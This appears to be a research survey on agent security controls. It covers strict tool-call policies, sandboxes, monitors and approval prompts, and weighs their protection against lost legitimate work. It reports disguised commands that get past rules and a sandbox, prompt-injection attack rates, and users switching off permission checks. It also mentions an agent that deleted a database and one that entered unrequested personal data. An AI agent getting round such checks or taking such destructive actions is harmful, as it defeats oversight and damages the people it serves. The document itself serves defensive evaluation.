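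The design has trouble with such programs because the reviewing model is given a command but not its effects. Wu and colleagues built Caper, which first runs each command in an isolated environment and reports the effects to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second. To check for false denials, they paired each task in the second set with a harmless version that used the same request and command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions. Without the report of effects, the same reviewing model blocked 61.8% of them, and harm was still 17.6%.

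Wu and colleagues tested their own system, and they didn't include attackers who adapt to it. The system also works only for commands whose effects stay inside the isolated environment. A payment or an email takes effect in someone else's system, so the reviewer has to judge it beforehand from a description.

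## Tests of what strict policies cost in completed work

When Wu and colleagues tested Caper, they paired each harmful program with a harmless counterpart to check for false denials. Strict policies need the same kind of test because attack figures don't measure how much ordinary work a policy blocks.

### What the tests measure

Studies of strict policies mostly use four measures:

- Legitimate tasks completed: the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes, usually with no attack under way. Many papers call this "benign utility".
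- False denials: the share of legitimate actions that the policy refuses, or the share of legitimate tasks in which it refuses at least one action.
- Attack success rate: the share of attempted attacks that achieve their aim.
- Delay and added computation: the time each check takes, and any extra calls to a language model.

A policy that refuses every tool call has a 0% success rate for attacks that need one, but it also has a 100% false-denial rate, and the agent completes no tasks. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a similar effect from a programming error that made part of a security system fail every time it ran. The software treated each failure as a denial, so the system looked safer although part of it had stopped working.

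The number of false denials can also differ from the number of lost tasks, because an agent may find another permitted way to finish after a refusal, or may fail at a task in which the policy refused nothing.

### How small error rates accumulate

Suppose a policy wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, and each refusal is independent of the others. If p is the false-denial rate per call and n is the number of calls, the share of runs without a wrongful refusal is:

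(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If a policy wrongly refuses 1% of calls, about 61% of 50-call runs would meet no wrongful refusal. If the agent recovers from half of the refusals, the rate of harmful refusals falls to 0.5% per call, and about 78% of runs would finish without one. With 200 calls, the two figures drop to 13% and 37%. For 95% of 50-call runs to avoid wrongful refusals altogether, the policy could wrongly refuse only about one call per thousand.

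These figures are an illustration, not a test result. Real refusals tend to cluster, because a grant that omits the ticketing system blocks every call to it. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more runs unaffected but does more damage to the rest. Recovery also varies widely, as it did in the Sapien tests. It can be harmful if the agent switches to a more powerful tool, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

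In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested a system that, like Sapien, enforces a policy written by a language model for each task. Shavit's policies cover tools, arguments and the order of steps. The test replayed recorded AgentDojo runs of an older model, GPT-4o. The strictest version cut attack success from 45.7% to 3.3%, but it flagged at least one call in 40% of the legitimate tasks, even though most runs were only three to five calls long. The list of permitted tools provided most of the protection, while the rules on the order of steps caused the most false alarms.

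A looser version dropped the ordering rules and let the agent read the user's own data freely. Shavit reports that it blocked 8.8% of legitimate tasks and that 4.3% of attacks succeeded. However, the 8.8% includes only tasks that were blocked outright, while the 4.3% applies only if the system also withholds the calls it flags. If flagged calls are withheld in legitimate tasks too, the share of those tasks blocked rises to 27.6%. Having a second model review the flagged calls reduced this to 21.1%, and the model released none of the harmful calls it was shown.

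If those tasks averaged four calls and the flags were independent, a flag rate of 27.6% per task would mean roughly 8% per call, and almost every 50-call run would be flagged at least once. This is a crude extrapolation, but it shows why a flag rate that is tolerable on a short task may be intolerable on one that takes an afternoon.

### Separate roles and an operating-system sandbox

Jing tested a design in which one component proposes an action, a second applies fixed rules, a third carries out the action and a fourth audits the record. Each approval is valid once and only for the exact file that the second component checked. The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary operations and 122 attempts to get past the rules by disguising a forbidden action. The main comparison excludes five of the disguised actions because they could never have run, leaving 117.

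Jing compared eight variants. Four of them show where the protection came from:

| Configuration | Disguised actions that got through, of 117 | Ordinary operations denied, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0 |
| Fixed rules applied to the command text | 43.6% | 0 |
| Full design, without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0 |
| Full design, with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 6 (11.1%) |

The sandbox, an isolated environment, applies its limits however a command is worded. In the full design, 36 disguised actions got through to the sandbox, which stopped 27 of them. A company that copied only the rules and approvals would therefore get much weaker protection than the headline figure of 7.7% suggests.

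All six false denials also appeared when Jing added the sandbox. The rules allowed the agent to write in its workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the current working folder. So the agent could get permission for an action and still be unable to carry it out. This is partly a configuration error, which a company could reduce by having the rules and the sandbox allow the same folders. With only 54 cases, the 95% interval for the false-denial rate runs from 5.2% to 22.2%.

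Most of the results for the final configuration come from a model of how the sandbox behaves. That model first produced 11 denials, but Jing removed five after finding that it had misclassified reads as writes. When Jing ran disguised actions against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it (7.6%) took effect. The rate was almost the same as in the model, but the model had predicted none of these five actions. One deleted a file outside the workspace, on another drive. The sandbox's contribution is better established, because switching it off turned 45 of 88 refusals and other outcomes into executed actions and never did the reverse.

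Jing also counts a request for human approval as though the action had run. That makes the attack results conservative, but it understates how many ordinary operations a closed configuration would block, since it would refuse any that needed approval. The cases are single actions on one Windows computer, so the 11.1% doesn't measure the share of tasks that would fail or the error rate in everyday work.

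Instructing the model blocks fewer ordinary tasks but gives little protection. Jing told three models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous and gave them no other safeguard. Claude Opus 5 failed to proceed in only 1 of 30 ordinary cases, but it let through 53 of 59 disguised actions, where a request for approval again counts as permission.

### Rules compiled from written policies

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns the written policies that many companies already have for their staff into fixed rules that check an agent's tool calls. A language model proposes the rules once, in advance, and ordinary software looks for rules that can't work. One retail policy required customers to be authenticated at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools used for authentication. The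 software found structural defects in 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer.

Yu and colleagues tested the corrected rules on simulated customer service. In the airline test, the share of changes to records that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The share of tasks completed on a single attempt rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be due to chance, but the share completed on all three attempts rose significantly, from 23.0% to 37.0%. In the retail test, completion fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, which was not a significant change.

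A stricter policy can help an agent complete tasks. In the airline test, making a forbidden change to a booking counted as failing the task, but if the policy blocked the change, the agent could try something else. Most blocked changes lacked the customer's confirmation, which the agent could then request. Agents would probably complete fewer tasks under a closed configuration that didn't let them request it.

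The cost was much higher in some of the AgentDojo tests, for which Yu and colleagues wrote the policies themselves:

| Type of work | Attack success, before and after | Legitimate tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

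Much of the difference depends on who names the target of an action. The main rule lets an agent write to a person, channel or address only if the user has named it, with an exception in banking for payees already in the transaction history. In messaging, a user might ask the agent to send the team a summary of an article that a colleague posted. The agent has to get the link from a message, which is also where it would find an attacker's link, so the rule treats both the same way. The losses in banking and travel were too small to rule out chance.

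The same problem arose in a banking task where the agent had to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. The rule refused the legitimate payment along with the fraudulent ones. The exception for known payees avoids many such refusals, but in 8 of 288 attacked runs it let the agent send an unrequested payment to someone already in the payment history. None of those payments reached the attacker's account, but the user still lost the money.

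Some wrong rules are hard to detect even in testing. The airline's policy bans changing the flights on a basic economy booking but allows a cabin upgrade. The compiled rule blocked both. The separate rules that Yu and colleagues used to measure violations contained the same mistake, so the researchers found the false denials only by examining individual conversations.

### Tools refused before work begins

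A company can also lose useful work by rejecting a tool before any agent has used it. Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*, tested a system that inspects tools and decides whether to reject them, admit them with restrictions or admit them fully. They used eight harmless tools and eight malicious ones. With their main set of logical rules, the outcome changed as the system gathered more evidence:

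| Evidence available | Harmless tools rejected, of 8 | Harmless tools restricted, of 8 | Malicious tools rejected, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Plus operating-system activity | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Plus effects seen in a trial run | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Plus source code | 2 | 6 | 7 |

The system never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, and it rejected most harmless tools when it had only a description. When it read the source code, it identified one more malicious tool, but it also found powerful functions in legitimate software. It rejected two harmless tools at this stage, including a terminal controller, which an administrator might use precisely because it can run other programs. A simpler system based on risk scores rejected five harmless tools at the same stage, though it also caught all eight malicious ones.

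Ravindran and Deochake's system reached 88% accuracy with the evidence from trial runs, but this figure counts a restricted tool as allowed. That hides some of the work a company could lose, because a restricted tool may no longer do the job. The study doesn't measure how many tasks an agent could finish with restricted tools. In a separate test, the system correctly judged all 20 proposed tool uses, but the researchers had designed the rules and the scenarios together.

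### CaMeL and the designs that followed

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, already showed the trade-off between security and completed work. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model processes emails, documents and other untrusted content but can't use tools. Software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the data against security policies before each tool call.

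This arrangement can be proven to prevent hidden instructions from adding a step to the program, though they may affect which of the planned branches it takes. They can still influence the data, for example by making a summary false. The program also has to cover whatever the agent might find, which is difficult when the next step depends on a document's contents.

Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL's main published result was 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and that the loss ranged from 3 to 32 points across six model configurations. Developers of later systems got lower completion when they reran it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 legitimate tasks, while SecureClaw itself completed 59 and let 4 attacks succeed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's data policies halved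 its completion rate on banking tasks, to 37.5%. These reruns don't give a reliable ranking, because they used different models or adapted versions of CaMeL and the developers had their own designs to promote.

Later systems changed different parts of the design. SecureClaw lets the agent choose its next step after seeing the last result, instead of following a program written in advance. LLMbda adds a way to retry a failed plan without losing track of untrusted data. Its completion rate was roughly double that of CaMeL with policies on, and attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds rules about sequences of actions, because CaMeL's policies apply to only one moment at a time. Sapien's rules also cover sequences, and they reduced task completion only slightly.

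In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that the guarantee also breaks when protected agents work together, because one agent can pass untrusted text to another as part of a request, and the second agent then treats it as a trusted instruction. Their version of CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 0.0% of the time with this version, compared with 0.2% when each agent was protected separately and 12.9% with no protection. The loss of completed tasks tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. However, the tests did not use CaMeL's data policies, and those policies caused the large loss in the LLMbda rerun.

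### How much delay the checks add

Applying a fixed rule takes almost no time. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 3 microseconds per decision, and Shavit measured a median of 5.7 microseconds. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a local decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with a reported 53 milliseconds for another system that looked up permissions in the cloud. A model response takes seconds, so nobody would notice the delay from applying the rule.

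The steps around a rule check take longer than the check itself. *CATP* (2026) measured about 85 milliseconds per call to load the policy, apply it and write a secure log entry in Claude Code and Codex. That was about 60% more than the same operation without a policy, but the test used a stub in place of the language model. Over 50 calls, the delay would add up to a little over four seconds. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) recorded 3.7 milliseconds for a content check and 6.3 milliseconds for a log entry in a working product, well under 0.2% of the total time.

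Other steps in a zero-trust system can add more delay. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) estimates that issuing a short-lived credential takes tens of milliseconds and checking the state of a device takes up to hundreds. In *ActPlane* (2026), enforcement in the operating system slowed replayed agent work by 1.9% and heavy software builds by up to 8.4%.

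Scanning the content of a request can take far longer than deciding whether to allow it. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), checking the rules took about 0.04 milliseconds, but a scanner for personal data added an average of 2.4 seconds. At that speed, scanning 50 calls would take two minutes. The measurement is rough, since the average fell when the researchers added a second scanner.

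Using a model as the checker also adds delay. When Yu and colleagues replaced their fixed rules with a model that read the conversation before each change, the average simulation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. CaMeL needs extra model calls too. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), it took 26.6 seconds per run, about six times as long as Progent, which checks each call against task-specific permissions.

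Delays can grow as a system stays in use and its log gets longer. In Jing's first version, finding the oldest entry in a log of 50,000 took 676 milliseconds because the software read the whole file. An improved version took 228 milliseconds for the oldest entry and less than 1 millisecond for the newest. When eight processes wrote to the log at once, it lost 31% of the entries. Locking the file solved this but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

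### From test sets to company systems

The delay figures probably apply best to other deployments, because they depend mainly on the software rather than the kind of work. The completion figures depend heavily on the tasks. Paying suppliers from an approved list is similar to the work in the banking test, while following up on whatever turns up in a shared channel is closer to the messaging test. Yu and colleagues use this difference between tasks to explain their own results, but they haven't tested whether it predicts how much work agents would complete under a strict policy elsewhere.

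The attack results are harder to apply to today's agents. When Shavit tried a current agent in a small live test, none of the attacks succeeded even without the audit. The fall in attack success from 45.7% to 3.3% therefore overstates what a company would gain against the same attacks now. The test doesn't show that current agents are safe, because the attacks weren't adapted to the agent or its defences.

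Some false denials will remain however carefully a company writes its rules. Yang (2026) points out in *AgentTrust* that the same database command can be routine in one case and theft in another, so a rule that blocks the theft also blocks the routine use. Extra handwritten rules raised overall accuracy from 48% to 56% but did not improve it in three categories where intent matters. Yang's system, which adds a language model, never blocked a harmless action outright in 45,000 replayed actions. But when it is unsure, it can issue a warning or ask for a review, whereas a closed configuration has to refuse.

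A company can get more relevant figures by replaying its rules over records of its own agents' work. Yu and colleagues did this with a telecoms policy that required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiled rule had the condition backwards and would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs. Replay can also overstate how much work the rules would prevent, because a recorded agent can't respond to a refusal. In the airline test, the rules refused 31 of 43 flight changes when replayed over successful runs, but agents working live under those rules completed at least as many tasks as before.

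## What organisations report about usefulness and workarounds

Few companies publish tests of their rules against records of their own agents' work. What they publish is mostly description, in engineering blogs, interviews and surveys. They describe four drawbacks: lost agent functions, time spent waiting for approval, the work of writing and maintaining rules, and staff moving to tools the company hasn't approved. A closed configuration avoids the waiting but is likely to increase the other three.

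### Functions lost

Some losses are obvious from a product's documentation. Lockdown Mode, for example, removes deep research and agent mode from ChatGPT. Other losses appear only when a company tries an agent on its own systems. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, May 2026) reports on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies that use AI in software development. In production, seven of the companies used only assistants that help with code and documentation, four gave agents narrow tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. Four of the twelve had also tried more capable systems without putting them into regular use.

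The interviewees described four barriers:

- Context: the information an agent needs is scattered across separately maintained sources, and there may be more of it than the model can take in at once.
- Proprietary content: models do poorly with a company's own programming languages, packages and hardware, which their training data barely covers.
- Unpredictability: an agent's behaviour is hard to bound, and tests can't establish that its output does what the company intended.
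- Confidentiality: some data may not leave the premises, so companies often use smaller local models that are less capable than those in the cloud.

Of these barriers, only confidentiality results from security policy, since an agent with unrestricted access would still struggle with a programming language it had never seen. But confidentiality rules can make that problem worse by keeping an agent from the documents it needs to understand the language. One company with its own languages and hardware ran local models in an isolated environment. Its code-review agents reportedly cut the time to resolve bugs from days or weeks to hours, so they were apparently useful despite strict limits on data. However, adapting the local models was expensive and only partly successful.

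Companies also restrict agents because the agents make mistakes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which surveyed 306 practitioners, found that organisations often keep early agents internal, where staff can correct an error before it reaches a customer. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) reports that 68% of production agents in that study ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Agents have improved since then, but if a company would have restricted an agent this way anyway, its security policy didn't cause the lost work.

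*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), published by Singapore's regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes "an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness". OpenClaw serves mainly as a personal assistant, and an assistant needs autonomy and broad access to data to be of much help. The report draws on the experience of the government agencies GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency, and of companies including Grab, Microsoft and Tencent, all of which had experimented with OpenClaw.

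Following IMDA's advice means giving up much of that help. IMDA advises organisations to keep the open-source version of OpenClaw out of core production systems and away from sensitive data. It recommends replacing one general assistant with several agents that have narrow roles, and requiring a person's approval for payments, deletions of critical data and messages sent on the organisation's behalf. It also advises against leaving an agent unsupervised for long periods. Under these rules, OpenClaw could still compile research or coordinate schedules, but it couldn't do the invoice agent's work.

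This caution is partly specific to OpenClaw, which began as a hobby project and had more than 400 reported vulnerabilities by late April 2026. For critical systems, IMDA recommends enterprise products with built-in identity management and policy enforcement, so it doesn't advise companies to keep every agent out of their accounts. The case study pools the participants' advice. It doesn't report separately what GovTech or Grab lost by working this way, and it doesn't measure costs.

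GovTech ran a trial of AI agents with Google, IMDA and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore for about four months from August 2025. According to the Cyber Security Agency's *AI Agents* (2026), the agents operated a computer through its screen to test government websites, check chatbots for safety and help people apply for social assistance. In the social assistance test, the testers gave the agent personal information that the application didn't require. The agent entered some of it anyway in a significant number of cases, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore AI agents sandbox reveals efficiency gains but also significant risks*.

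More personal data can help an agent interpret what it reads and complete a form correctly, but it also increases what can leak. A closed configuration could supply only the fields the form requires, but someone would have to identify those fields beforehand, and the agent would lose background that might have helped it notice a mistake. The agencies preferred to match oversight to risk, approving riskier actions in advance and reviewing reversible ones later.

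### Time spent waiting for approval

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted auto mode, its users "ship about 25% more PRs". A PR (pull request) is a proposed software change that other developers can review before adding it to the product. Auto mode reviews actions without stopping to ask the user, so the increase may reflect work that approval prompts would otherwise delay.

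The rise in pull requests that Anthropic reports doesn't establish that auto mode caused it, because Anthropic doesn't say whom it compared. If it compared users of auto mode with colleagues who kept manual approval, the early adopters may already have used agents more, or had more work that suits agents, such as routine updates with good automated tests. They would have produced more pull requests in either mode. If Anthropic compared the same people before and after they switched, a better model or a busier month could explain the rise. Assigning auto mode to some teams at random would have dealt with both problems.

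The number of pull requests is also a poor measure of useful work, since a developer can split one change into three pull requests. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which pull requests co-written with AI went through faster than human-only ones and received fewer recorded comments and reviews. A higher count may therefore partly reflect lighter checking. They also cite a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers, who believed the tools had made them faster, so customers' impressions of their own productivity may also be wrong.

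Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, the 25% would measure the loss from using manual approval instead of automated review, not the loss from work that a closed configuration refuses.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), which Anthropic published alongside the 25% figure, includes more detailed accounts of the waiting from three customers. It reports that, across all use of Claude Code, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers disliked watching over approval prompts, but the company considered skipping permission checks too dangerous. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, had built his own substitute, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. With auto mode, Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m.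 and had three pull requests in the morning, whereas under manual approval the agent could have stopped at its first prompt and waited all night.

Martin Emde, who works on AI tools for developers at the payroll software company Gusto, said that permission fatigue had slowed the team down. Work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to folders. Since mid-May 2026, about 10% of the team's session transcripts have included at least one denial by auto mode. Some of the blocked actions may have been harmless, so this figure can't establish either of Vorwerck's conclusions, that auto mode is useful and that it doesn't hold up legitimate tasks. Emde's colleague Chad Kunsman said that the reasons auto mode gave for stopping him made sense, but he still checks each tool call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure.

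Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, and none of them reported how many hours they saved. Their accounts are better evidence that developers find prompts tiresome than that removing the prompts makes a company more productive.

Waiting can also move to a later stage, when people review the agents' work. If agents produce 25% more pull requests, reviewers have that many more to read. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, reported that Amazon's retail division had a jump in outages caused by its own AI agents and now requires senior staff to sign off on junior engineers' AI-assisted changes. In the interviews by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues, every company that gave agents bounded tasks required at least that a person verify the results, and one company subject to safety regulations required two people for each code review.

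Two US officials disagreed about whether agencies can provide this much human attention. At a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human must "always" be in the loop and that his agency was doing this. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step after cutbacks and with limited contract support. MeriTalk (2026), which reported the exchange, says Rojas wanted tools to do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring.

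Rojas's and Phogat's positions are closer than they may seem. Rojas was not arguing for loose permissions, and said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges. Phogat didn't specify whether a person must approve every action or only supervise the work. If he meant every action, Rojas has the stronger argument on staffing, and the experiment in which people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89% suggests that extra approvers might add little protection. But a report after the event comes too late to stop a payment or a leak, so Rojas's approach depends on how well the restricted privileges prevent such actions.

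Neither official gave figures for staff time or errors, so it is unclear how many people either approach would need. Their disagreement is evidence of the pressure agencies are under.

### Labour to write and maintain rules

When a company restricts an agent's privileges, its staff write rules instead of approving actions. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees and connected it to core systems such as Salesforce and Snowflake. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, told Vorwerck that compiling lists of approved commands by hand was tedious and that the system kept rejecting piped commands. A piped command passes the output of one command to another, so a developer can combine familiar commands in ways the list doesn't cover.

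Garner adopted auto mode and no longer depends on those lists, but it kept some rules. Magnussen set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people because he didn't want Claude to speak for him. Engineers at Nuro block certain destructive commands outright. Both companies let a model judge whatever their few prohibitions don't cover. A short list of prohibitions takes much less upkeep than a long list of permissions, but it protects only against the dangers someone thought of. A closed configuration can't replace its list of permissions with a list of prohibitions.

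Brex, a financial technology company, had similar trouble when it deployed OpenClaw agents. Franceschi (2026) writes in *CrabTrap* that each new capability meant adjusting another access token by hand or auditing another system. He says existing guardrails were either too restrictive for the agent to do its job or too specialised to scale.

Brex responded by building CrabTrap, a proxy that examines every web request an agent makes. Fixed rules decide familiar requests in microseconds, and rules that block a request override rules that allow it. If no rule matches, a language model judges the request against a written policy. In one production use, fewer than 3% of requests needed the model, because agents fall into predictable patterns and Brex can write rules for the common ones.

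CrabTrap also drafts its written policies from records of an agent's past activity. Franceschi says a few days of traffic produced policies that matched human judgment on the vast majority of requests held back for testing, though he gives no percentage. Brex can replay thousands of past requests against a new policy in minutes.

This saves a good deal of writing, but a policy based on past behaviour can also allow unwanted actions to continue. If the invoice agent has been renewing subscriptions, the draft may permit renewals, so someone still has to decide which actions belong to the agent's job. At Brex, the records also showed how many needless requests the agents were making, and engineers removed tools and whole categories of requests. In that respect a stricter policy reduced waste, although Franceschi doesn't say by how much.

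At Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and payments company, a central security team does much of this work. Its platform, Palana, runs hundreds of agents, each in its own isolated environment. Grab's *Palana (Part 1)* says the company didn't want to forbid network access, because agents are useful only if they can reach tools and services. Palana sends the agents' outbound web requests through a proxy that checks them against a policy, records the result and can add credentials that the agent never holds.

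Agents on Grab's Palana platform start with no access. If an agent needs an internal service, it gets access to that service only and can't use it to reach the rest of the network. An employee can set up an agent with a few commands or through a web portal, and the platform creates the storage, accounts and network rules automatically. Access is therefore almost as narrow as in a closed configuration, but teams don't each have to write their own rules from scratch. Grab hasn't published how much labour Palana took to build or how many requests its policies refuse by mistake.

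### Staff who work around the rules

Grab made the safe route easy because it expected people to avoid a difficult one. It says teams that have to learn several specialised configuration systems before they can try an agent "will work around it". Clinton, at Anthropic, similarly argues that refusing requests for agents leads to "shadow adoption", in which employees use agents that the company can't monitor and usually can't switch off. He blames most of it on slow approval.

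Clinton works for a company that sells agents, so he has an interest in telling security managers not to refuse them. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it matters because a closed configuration restricts only the agents that run under it. If an employee whose request was refused pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot, the company loses both the agent's help and the protection of its data. Controls on the core system can limit the damage. If payroll accepts only registered agents, an unapproved agent can't change it, but an agent running under the employee's own login may still get in.

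Employees can also work around the checks in an approved tool. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The second step is fairly ordinary and less drastic than the first, so the figure overstates how many people abandoned the checks. Anthropic also says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto towards bypassing the checks entirely. A closed configuration would need settings that employees can't change, or they could bypass its checks too.

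Anthropic responded to slow approval by letting staff build agents where the security team can see them. Its compliance teams, which include people who aren't engineers, made agents on an internal platform to answer security questionnaires and flag changes in suppliers' terms. GovTech is also trying to keep agents visible. It is developing a registry to track the owners and activities of agents used by Singapore's 150,000 public officers, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). A company needs to know which agents it has before it can sensibly grant or refuse them access, although a registry doesn't restrict agents by itself.

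### How few companies can stop an agent

Many companies couldn't enforce a closed configuration at present. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) surveyed 1,253 security and IT professionals early in the year and asked whether their organisations could prevent a risky action by an agent before it happened:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Yes, the organisation can block agents' actions as they happen | 9% |
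| It can prevent some actions but not all | 24% |
| It would see the action only in the logs afterwards | 35% |
| It has no visibility into agents' actions | 32% |

Netskope, which sells security products for AI, supported and published the survey, and the report presents the results in a way that suits that business. The report says that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after the fact, but this includes the 24% that can prevent some actions. The fairer figure is the 67% that rely on logs or see nothing.

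Some of those organisations may have had few or no agents to stop. In answer to another question, 34% said they used agents only in experiments and 10% said they prohibited them. The published figures don't separate these respondents from the organisations with agents in production, so they can't support the report's claim that fewer than one in ten organisations *running* agents can stop one. The stated margin of error of 2.8 percentage points doesn't account for this mix of respondents.

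The survey provides even weaker evidence on workarounds, because it doesn't show how many organisations with a ban also had shadow use of agents, or whether a ban made shadow use more common. Shadow use (23% of answers) and a ban (10%) were separate answers to the same question, and respondents apparently had to choose one, since the shares for all the answers add up to 100%. The report nevertheless concludes from these two figures that bans often lead people to use agents in secret.

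The answers about existing controls are more useful for judging how much function a company would lose under a strict policy. While 62% of respondents said their organisations applied zero trust to AI at least partly, 65% said their current zero-trust controls didn't secure non-human identities, which include agents, and 42% said they could only allow or block a whole AI application. Companies with only that choice can't let an agent read invoices but stop it from making payments, so they have to block both. Finer controls would let them block the same dangerous action while losing far fewer functions.

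Of the respondents, 29% said existing AI tools had caused a minor operational problem in the previous year, and 8% reported a significant disruption. The survey didn't compare companies by how strict their controls were, so it can't show how many of these problems a closed configuration would have prevented.

### An output figure from a restricted environment

None of these organisations has published output figures from before and after a move to a fully closed configuration, and any such figures from other companies are hard to find. The nearest case is probably the payments company Stripe, whose coding agents work unattended in a tightly restricted environment. Stripe's *Minions* reports that the company merges more than 1,300 pull requests written by these agents each week. People review the changes but write none of the code. InfoQ's *Stripe Engineers Deploy Minions, Autonomous Agents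 Producing Thousands of Pull Requests Weekly* (2026) covered the figure in March.

Each agent works on a devbox, a disposable cloud machine with a copy of Stripe's code. The devbox has no access to real customer data or production services and can't connect to arbitrary internet addresses. Stripe's internal tool server offers nearly 500 tools, but the agents get a small selection by default, and a separate control framework prevents destructive actions. Because a mistake can damage only one devbox, the agents run without confirmation prompts. The work goes through at most two rounds of the full automated tests before it goes back to an engineer.

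Stripe's setup isn't fully closed. The agents have full permissions on the devbox, and engineers can give their own agents additional groups of tools. Stripe also built devboxes for its human engineers long before it had coding agents, so isolating the agents took less work than it would at a company starting from nothing. The count had risen from 1,000 a week since Stripe's previous post, but Stripe doesn't report what the same agents would have produced with wider access, or which tasks engineers kept for themselves because the agents couldn't do them.

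The figure does show that agents can complete a large amount of work without production access or approval prompts. Software development suits this arrangement unusually well because an agent can change and test a copy of the code, and a person can inspect the result before it affects anyone. To complete some other tasks, such as paying an invoice, an agent needs access to the live system.

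## Choosing a setting for each kind of action

Most of an invoice agent's work carries far less risk than a payment, so one setting for the whole agent is a poor fit. The agent can't read an invoice if the company refuses everything, and can move money unsupervised if the company allows everything. It is better to choose a setting for each combination of action and type of data, because the same function can do different harm depending on the data. Misreading a supplier's invoice causes a bookkeeping error, while repeating an employee's medical claim to outsiders permanently breaches that person's privacy.

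Whether an action should be allowed can also change from one day to the next. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), a benchmark of simulated company tasks, gives the example of an accounts-payable supervisor who asks an agent to approve a payment of 86,400. The standing limit is 100,000, but a notice lowers it to 50,000. The agent may approve the payment only if the notice hasn't yet taken effect. A setting for payments therefore needs conditions that software can check against current records.

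### Judging the possible harm

Clinton describes four questions that Anthropic's security team asks about each proposed use of an agent:

- What untrusted content does it read? This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or change, such as outside email.
- What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
- How much harm could it do if it went wrong? The quick estimate is scope times severity, so access to one file counts for less than access to the whole organisation's files.
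- What can the company observe? Its security monitoring should receive the agent's actions and distinguish them from the user's.

An agent that can change records can do harm even if it reads no untrusted content. The PocketOS agent, for example, had apparently read nothing hostile when it deleted the database. Clinton says that the risk specific to agents is near zero without untrusted content and that the company should then move quickly, which is too generous for an agent like this one. The questions about actions and harm matter more here, and a company can ask them again for each action.

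One way to choose a setting is by the agent's "maximum completed effect", which OpenAI's guide defines as the most serious outcome the agent can produce before a further independent decision. An agent that can only draft payments can at worst produce a false draft, while one that can send an unlimited number of payments of up to $5,000 each can empty the bank account. Requiring approval before each payment lowers the maximum completed effect but does not reduce what OpenAI calls the "reachable surface", which is everything the agent can read, change or contact.

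*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) lists five properties that should limit how far a company automates an action: how severe an error would be, whether someone can undo it, whether there is time for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the inputs. It ranks reversibility first because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". A company can weigh a cost against a benefit, which is much harder with a permanent loss.

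For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI ranks actions by the risk that data will leak:

| Risk | Actions |
|---|---|
| High | Any read or write in an untrusted app; writes in a trusted app if outsiders might see the result |
| Medium | Reads in a trusted app; searches of an index that administrators manage; writes in a trusted app that only trusted people can see |

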